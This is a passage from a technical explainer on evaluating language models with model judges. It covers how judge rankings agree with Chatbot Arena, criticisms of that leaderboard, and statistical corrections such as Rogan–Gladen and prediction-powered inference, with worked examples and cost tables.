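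Agreeing with people on barely two-thirds of the votes (excluding ties) was enough to rank 20 different models very well. But Claude's ranking was clearly worse than Gemini's, even though the two agreed with people almost equally often, probably because Claude's errors favored particular models more and so canceled out less. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the judges with the highest accuracy on single comparisons weren't always the ones that ranked models best. Anyone who uses a judge to rank models has to test its rankings, preferably on models as similar to one another as those in the planned comparison.

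### Doubts about the human ranking

All comparisons with Chatbot Arena assume that its ranking is a good standard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* calls it only a "silver standard", because internet users may respond to surface features and overlook things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. If voters and judges both prefer long, well-formatted answers, their rankings will match for the wrong reason.

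To test whether a shared taste in style explained the agreement, Li and colleagues adjusted both the human rankings and the judge's scores for length and formatting. Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation with the style-controlled human rankings was 0.95 before they adjusted the judge's scores and 0.99 afterwards, so shared taste in style can't have been the main source of agreement in 2024. On the newer models that Liu and colleagues used, the same adjustment to Arena-Hard lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88, so it doesn't always bring judges closer to people.

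Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a more serious criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

This is the same selection effect that inflates the best score among several checkpoints. With 27 equally good versions and standard errors of 5 Arena points, the best score would be too high by about 10 points on average. A 10-point difference changes the expected win rate in a direct comparison by only 1.4 percentage points, but it is enough to reorder closely ranked models. If the versions also differ in style, a company can gain a much larger advantage by picking the one that best suits the site's voters.

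Singh and colleagues also found that companies had very unequal access to Chatbot Arena data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, so training on such data could help a model do better with both the voters and the judge. The two rankings would then continue to match even if the model had improved only on that kind of prompt.

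Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say their concerns began when one of their models seemed to appear less often than larger companies' models. They raised the matter with the operators in November 2024. The next month the operators published a policy committing them to consistent sampling, but Singh and colleagues report that they still saw differences. They also acknowledge that the site began as an academic project and that its problems may have built up through concessions to large providers.

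These criticisms affect the validation studies to different degrees. Xu and colleagues write that they expect little effect on their results because most of their human data date from before June 2023. However, their comparisons with AlpacaEval and WildBench use the leaderboard of May 2024, which falls within the period that Singh and colleagues examined. The criticisms apply much less to the experiment by Frick and colleagues. They paired the nine tuned models evenly, hid the models' names until after each vote, and reported every model's score, so no company could test privately and keep only its best result.

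## Correcting a judge's win rate with a small set of human labels

A researcher who doesn't know whether a judge shares people's preferences can ask people to compare the answers on some of the prompts, then use their verdicts to correct the judge's win rate on the rest. The prompts with verdicts from both people and the judge are called the calibration set.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Leave ties aside for now, and let $\theta$ be the human win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the tested model's answer. Two numbers describe how the judge's verdicts relate to theirs:

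- The sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's answer, counting only prompts where people prefer that answer.
- The specificity $q_0$ is the share on which the judge picks the opponent's answer, counting only prompts where people prefer the opponent's.

The judge can award the tested model a win correctly or by mistake. Correct wins make up a share $\theta q_1$ of all prompts, and mistaken ones a share $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$. The expected win rate from the judge is therefore

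$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity 0.7, so the judge makes more mistakes in the tested model's favor than against it.

| Human win rate | Judge's expected win rate |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

If a new method raises the human win rate from 50% to 60%, the judge's win rate rises from 60% to 66%. Because the gain shrinks from 10 points to 6, a researcher needs about 2.6 times as many prompts to detect it with the judge as with human labels. With unlimited prompts, the judge's win rates would still be 60% and 66%.

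Rearranging the formula shows where the shrinkage comes from:

$$p=(1-q_0)+(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta.$$

The factor in front of $\theta$ is called Youden's index, or $J$. It is 1 for a judge that always agrees with people and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to theirs. Here it is 0.6, so every true gap in win rate between methods shrinks to 60% of its size. The judge still ranks the methods correctly as long as $J$ is positive and both error rates are the same for every method.

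### When the judge's errors depend on the method

Suppose methods A and B each win 50% of human comparisons against the same opponent. The judge has the error rates above for method A. Method B writes longer answers, and the judge wrongly prefers them more often than it does A's, so its specificity for B is only 0.6. The judge's win rate is then 60% for A and 65% for B. If people preferred B's answers only 45% of the time, B would still get 62.5% from the judge and rank above A, the better method.

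Error rates did differ between methods in the DPO study. For GPT-4 with the prompt that mentions conciseness, the earlier estimates of its errors correspond to these rates:

| Tested model | Human win rate | GPT-4's win rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 58% | 54% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 32% | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Both rows used the same judge, instructions and opponent. When people preferred the opponent's summary, GPT-4 agreed far more often if the losing summary came from the supervised model than if it came from DPO. With 272 and 122 human judgments, a 26-point gap in specificity is unlikely to be due to chance.

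### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, we can solve the formula for the human win rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{J}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval.

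In a hypothetical calibration set of 100 prompts, people prefer the tested model's answer on 60, and the judge agrees on 54 of those. People prefer the opponent's answer on the other 40, and the judge agrees on 28. This gives the judge a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. On 1,000 further prompts labeled only by the judge, the tested model wins 64%. The corrected win rate is (0.64 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 56.7%.

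The error rates come from only 60 and 40 prompts, so they are uncertain too. Writing $n$ for the number of prompts with only a judge's verdict, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the calibration prompts on which people preferred the tested model and the opponent, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}}.$$

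The first term under the root is the sampling error of the judge's win rate, and the other two are the errors in the specificity and the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary verdicts to each count and shift the center slightly, much as the Wilson interval does, so that their interval works on small samples.

In the example, the corrected win rate has a 95% interval from 42% to 70%. The human verdicts alone give 60%, with an interval from 50% to 70%, so the correction makes the estimate less precise than using no judge at all. The calibration set accounts for about 86% of the corrected estimate's variance, so judging more prompts would hardly narrow the interval.

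This happens because the Rogan–Gladen method uses the human verdicts only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence that people preferred the tested model on 60 of 100 prompts. It also divides every error by $J$. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone. That figure assumes unlimited judged prompts and a win rate of 50%, the case most favorable to the correction.

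In a test on Chatbot Arena votes, Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the votes for calibration and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of random splits, depending on which of six models from 2023 they tested, but were 18 to 27 points wide on average. They also compared seven judges on this kind of data, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether the correction improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

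### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same data differently. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. It works in three steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts on the large set of prompts without human labels.
2. On the calibration set, subtract the judge's verdict from the human verdict on each prompt and average the differences.
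3. Add the two averages.

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i}_{\text{judge, many prompts}}+\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(Y_j-\hat Y_j\big)}_{\text{human minus judge, few prompts}}$$

Here $Y$ is the human verdict and $\hat Y$ is the judge's. In the example, the first average is 64%. On the calibration set, people preferred the tested model 60 times and the judge preferred it 66 times, so the mean difference is −6 points and the corrected win rate is 58%.

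If the calibration prompts are a random sample of all the prompts, the first average has an expected value equal to the judge's true win rate, and the second has an expected value equal to the human win rate minus the judge's. Adding the two cancels the judge's win rate, so the estimate is correct on average however biased the judge is, although a worse judge makes it noisier. The method also works if a tie counts as half a win or if the judge reports probabilities, since it only needs the judge's verdicts and the human labels to be numbers.

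The standard error comes from the two averages:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-\hat Y)}{m}.$$

On the calibration set, the difference is +1 on 6 prompts, −1 on 12 and 0 on 82, so its variance is 0.176. This is lower than the variance of a single human verdict, 0.24, which is why using the judge reduces the standard error from 4.9 points with the human labels alone to 4.5.

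With a poor judge, the differences vary more than the verdicts, and plain PPI is worse than ignoring the judge. A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by deciding how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda}=\bar Y_{\text{cal}}+\lambda\,\big(\hat p_{\text{new}}-\hat p_{\text{cal}}\big).$$

The formula starts from the human win rate on the calibration set, 60%. The judge gave the tested model a win rate of 66% on those prompts but only 64% on the new ones, which suggests that the calibration prompts slightly favored that model. With $\lambda=1$ the formula subtracts the full 2 points, as plain PPI does, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the judge. The value of $\lambda$ that gives the most precise estimate depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. In this example it is 0.58, so the estimate is 58.8%.

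| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, 1,000 prompts | 64.0% | 61–67% |
| Human labels alone, 100 prompts | 60.0% | 50–70% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 56.7% | 42–70% |
| PPI | 58.0% | 49–67% |
| Tuned PPI | 58.8% | 51–67% |

The judge's own interval is by far the narrowest, but it estimates the judge's preferences, not people's. Tuned PPI has the narrowest interval for people's preferences, about a fifth narrower than the one from the human labels alone. With tuned PPI, the 100 human labels give as much precision as about 154 would without a judge.

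### A comparison on real votes

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in theory, in simulations and on Chatbot Arena votes. They prove that on large samples plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. When each comparison is scored only as a win or a loss, tuned PPI is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Two other methods match it on large samples. One replaces each of the judge's verdicts with how often people preferred the tested model when the judge gave that verdict. The other estimates the win rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood.

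The simulations used 2,000 prompts, of which 1%, 5% or 10% had human labels. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, a true win rate of 10% is measured as 42% without correction. At a true rate of 50%, the two kinds of error cancel and the uncorrected rate has no bias. Tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than plain PPI. Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

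For the real data, Chen and colleagues used 414 to 494 human votes for each of three contests involving Claude Opus 4. They calibrated the methods on a random tenth of the votes and repeated this 1,000 times, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. All the intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

| Method | Coverage | Average width of interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
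| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 points |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35–44 points |
| Tuned PPI and its two equivalents | close to 90% | 27–30 points |

The uncorrected intervals never contained the true value in three of the six combinations of judge and contest. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude won 49.6% of the human votes, but GPT-4o-mini's estimated error rates imply that, as the judge, it would give Claude a win rate of about 65%.

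Error rates from such small calibration sets are unreliable. GPT-5.2's error rates as a judge in the same contest each came from only about 20 votes, so their standard errors are around 10 points. These error rates imply a judged win rate of 59%, but GPT-5.2's uncorrected interval contained 49.6% almost every time, so its real bias must have been much smaller.

The widths are also less impressive because the 41 to 49 human votes in the calibration set would, by the ordinary formula, have given 90% intervals 23 to 26 points wide on their own. The judges added no measurable precision, since their values of $J$, between 0.14 and 0.46, were too low for a few hundred extra verdicts to matter.

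### How much a judge can add

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how far any such method can go. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the human verdict and the judge's verdict across prompts. They prove that for win-or-loss verdicts no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, however many prompts the judge evaluates. The proof assumes that the labelled prompts are a random sample and that the method uses only the two verdicts, not the content of the prompts. Tuned PPI reaches this limit when the judged prompts are unlimited.

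Their best-known result further assumes that the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds. Then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the judge can make the human labels worth at most twice their number. The assumption fits most naturally on tests with right answers, where a judge that marks a new model by comparing its answers with the judge's own may well be less accurate than that model.

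Preference comparisons fit this assumption badly. The tested model's "success" is now its win rate, so the condition requires the judge's agreement with people to be no higher than that win rate. A tuned model might win 55% of its comparisons while the judge agrees with people on 75% of them. The factor-of-two limit then doesn't follow, even if the judge writes worse answers than the tested model does. The general limit still holds, and for a win rate of 50% with errors equally common in both directions it gives:

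| Judge's agreement with people | $\rho^2$ | What 100 human labels can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 68% | 0.13 | 115 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 133 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 156 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 526 |

So a factor of two is still a reasonable rule of thumb for preferences, though for a different reason. Judges rarely agree with single raters much more than 85% of the time. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched only 68% of nearly 40,000 Chatbot Arena votes. On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors below two for all six models when they used GPT-4's judgments in place of the experts'.

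Disagreement between people also limits the gain. By the earlier rough calculation for MT-Bench, a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a single rater only about 89% of the time. Even with this judge, 100 human labels would give an estimate no more precise than about 255 human labels would give without a judge.

High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that the judge will improve the win rate estimate. Suppose people prefer the tested model on 90% of prompts, and a judge picks it on a random 90%. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time and its win rate is exactly right, but its verdicts have zero correlation with theirs and contain no information about which prompts the model loses. A researcher who doesn't already know that the judge is unbiased gains nothing from using it.

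On exam questions, Dorner and colleagues also tried using the judge's probabilities instead of its hard verdicts. This always helped, but the factor stayed below two when the tested model was better than the judge or only slightly worse.

### Correcting a gap between two methods

To correct the judge's estimate of the gap between two methods that face a common opponent, people must label both methods' comparisons with that opponent on the same prompts. The researcher then applies PPI to the per-prompt differences between the methods. The corrected estimate is the judge's average gap over many prompts, plus the average of the human gap minus the judge's gap over the few prompts that people labeled.

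The judge usually helps less here. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that if the judge's error rates are the same for both methods and the two have similar variances, the gain from adding a judge shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{1-r}{1-r_\varepsilon},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' human results across prompts, and $r_\varepsilon$ the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Pairing has already removed the variation that the two methods share, so the judge has less left to explain. In the running example, unlimited judged prompts could make 100 labels worth 163 for a single win rate. With $r=0.5$ and unrelated errors, they would be worth only 131 for a gap. The standard error of the gap would fall from about 5.0 to 4.4 points, still far too large to establish a 5-point improvement.

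Li measured how much adding a judge helped when comparing successive versions of coding agents, whose patches either passed a project's tests or didn't. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the interval for the gap between versions by only 5%.

Comparing the two methods' answers head to head avoids much of this difficulty. If both people and the judge do this, there is only one win rate to correct and one set of labels to collect, and every label comes from the two models being compared.

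### When the correction is worth its cost

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning such a study. With $m$ human labels and $n$ further prompts that only the judge sees, the labels are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,\dfrac{n}{n+m}}$$

labels without a judge. From simulations, Arawjo recommends a judge with a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and advises against using one below 0.2. For a win rate near 50% with balanced errors, these thresholds correspond to agreement of about 82% and 72%. GPT-5.2's 68% on Chatbot Arena votes would fall short of both.

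The calibration set in the example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.385. At the prices in AlpacaEval's documentation, a human verdict costs $0.30 and a verdict from the original GPT-4 judge about $0.014.

| Human labels | Further prompts for the judge | Worth in human labels | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | none | 100 | $30 |
| 100 | 300 | 141 | $35 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 154 | $45 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 162 | $167 |
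| 154 | none | 154 | $46 |

The design with 1,000 judged prompts saves one dollar compared with buying more human labels. A few hundred judged prompts would be a better choice, because they provide most of the benefit. The correction is more attractive when the judge is cheaper or the raters are more expensive. If each label needs a doctor's time and costs $10, the 54 extra labels are worth $540.

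With only 100 prompts, it is often sensible to have people judge all of them. This costs $30 per comparison at crowd-worker prices and leaves no judge bias to correct.

The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected ratings produced the most false alarms when agreement with people was 0.80–0.90 on common measures, a level usually described as almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk, but in one setting with a strongly biased judge and a kappa of 0.81, the tests still gave false alarms about 37% of the time.

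Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each method, on randomly chosen prompts. Researchers should adjust the judge's instructions on other data. If they rewrite the instructions until the judge matches the calibration labels, the judge will look better on those prompts than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. Also, if the judge matches all 30 labels, PPI estimates its bias as exactly zero, with no uncertainty, though 30 matches are compatible with an error rate of several percent.

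### Labels from other models or prompts

Reusing one calibration set for every new method would cost the least, but whether this works depends on what has changed since people labelled the set.

Suppose the judge still has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, but the old calibration set comes from a weak model that people preferred only 30% of the time. The judge gave that model a win rate of 48%, which is 18 points too high. A new model has a human win rate of 60%, and the judge gives it 66%. Plain PPI subtracts 18 points and reports 48%, while Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 60%. Rogan–Gladen's main advantage is that it stays accurate when the new model's win rate differs from the calibration set's, and this is why Lee and colleagues prefer it despite its wide intervals. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed the advantage by varying the share of positive labels in the calibration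 set from 30% to 70%. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while that paper's own method was off by 14 points at either extreme.

The advantage disappears if the error rates have changed, as they did between methods in the DPO study. Correcting the supervised model's 32% with the error rates for DPO gives −8%, an impossible win rate. Correcting DPO's 54% with the supervised model's error rates gives 84%, although people preferred DPO 58% of the time. In both cases the uncorrected figure was much closer to the human win rate.

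Li shows that if changes in the judge's error rates shift the new method's measured win rate by $\delta$, a correction based on the old method is off by $\delta/J$. In the earlier example, the judge overrated method B by 5 points relative to method A, so correcting B with A's error rates produces an error of 5/0.6, or 8.3 points. Among the coding agents, Li found that reusing labels from the previous version raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. These were pass-or-fail verdicts on code, so the figures may not carry over to preferences, but successive versions of an agent are about as similar to each other as the models in many alignment papers.

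Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem on exam questions, comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B with that of Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated leads for Gemma were:

| Subject | True lead | Judge alone | Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | Tuned PPI, separate labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +0.3 points | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
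| Biology | +4.8 points | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate labels for each model put the right model ahead, but the estimate was 10 points too high and its interval did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends publishing $J$ for each model, the difference between them, and intervals for all three. A clear difference is a good reason not to share labels, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still gave a false lead. The check also needs human labels for both models, so much of the labeling that sharing was supposed to avoid has to be done anyway.

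A more flexible correction is to learn a calibration map, a curve that turns the judge's score for a pair of answers into the probability that people prefer the first. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes how to average these probabilities over new prompts, counting a tie as half a win. The map can also use the topic or the answers' lengths, which helps if the judge's errors depend on them.

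Easy comparisons can make a calibration set misleading, as Sood's reanalysis of a public dataset illustrates. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5's verdicts counted as true. The judge was right in 22 of the 26 comparisons where it had a preference. Eighteen of the 26 were against a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge got all of those right. It was right in four of the other eight, which were against similar models.
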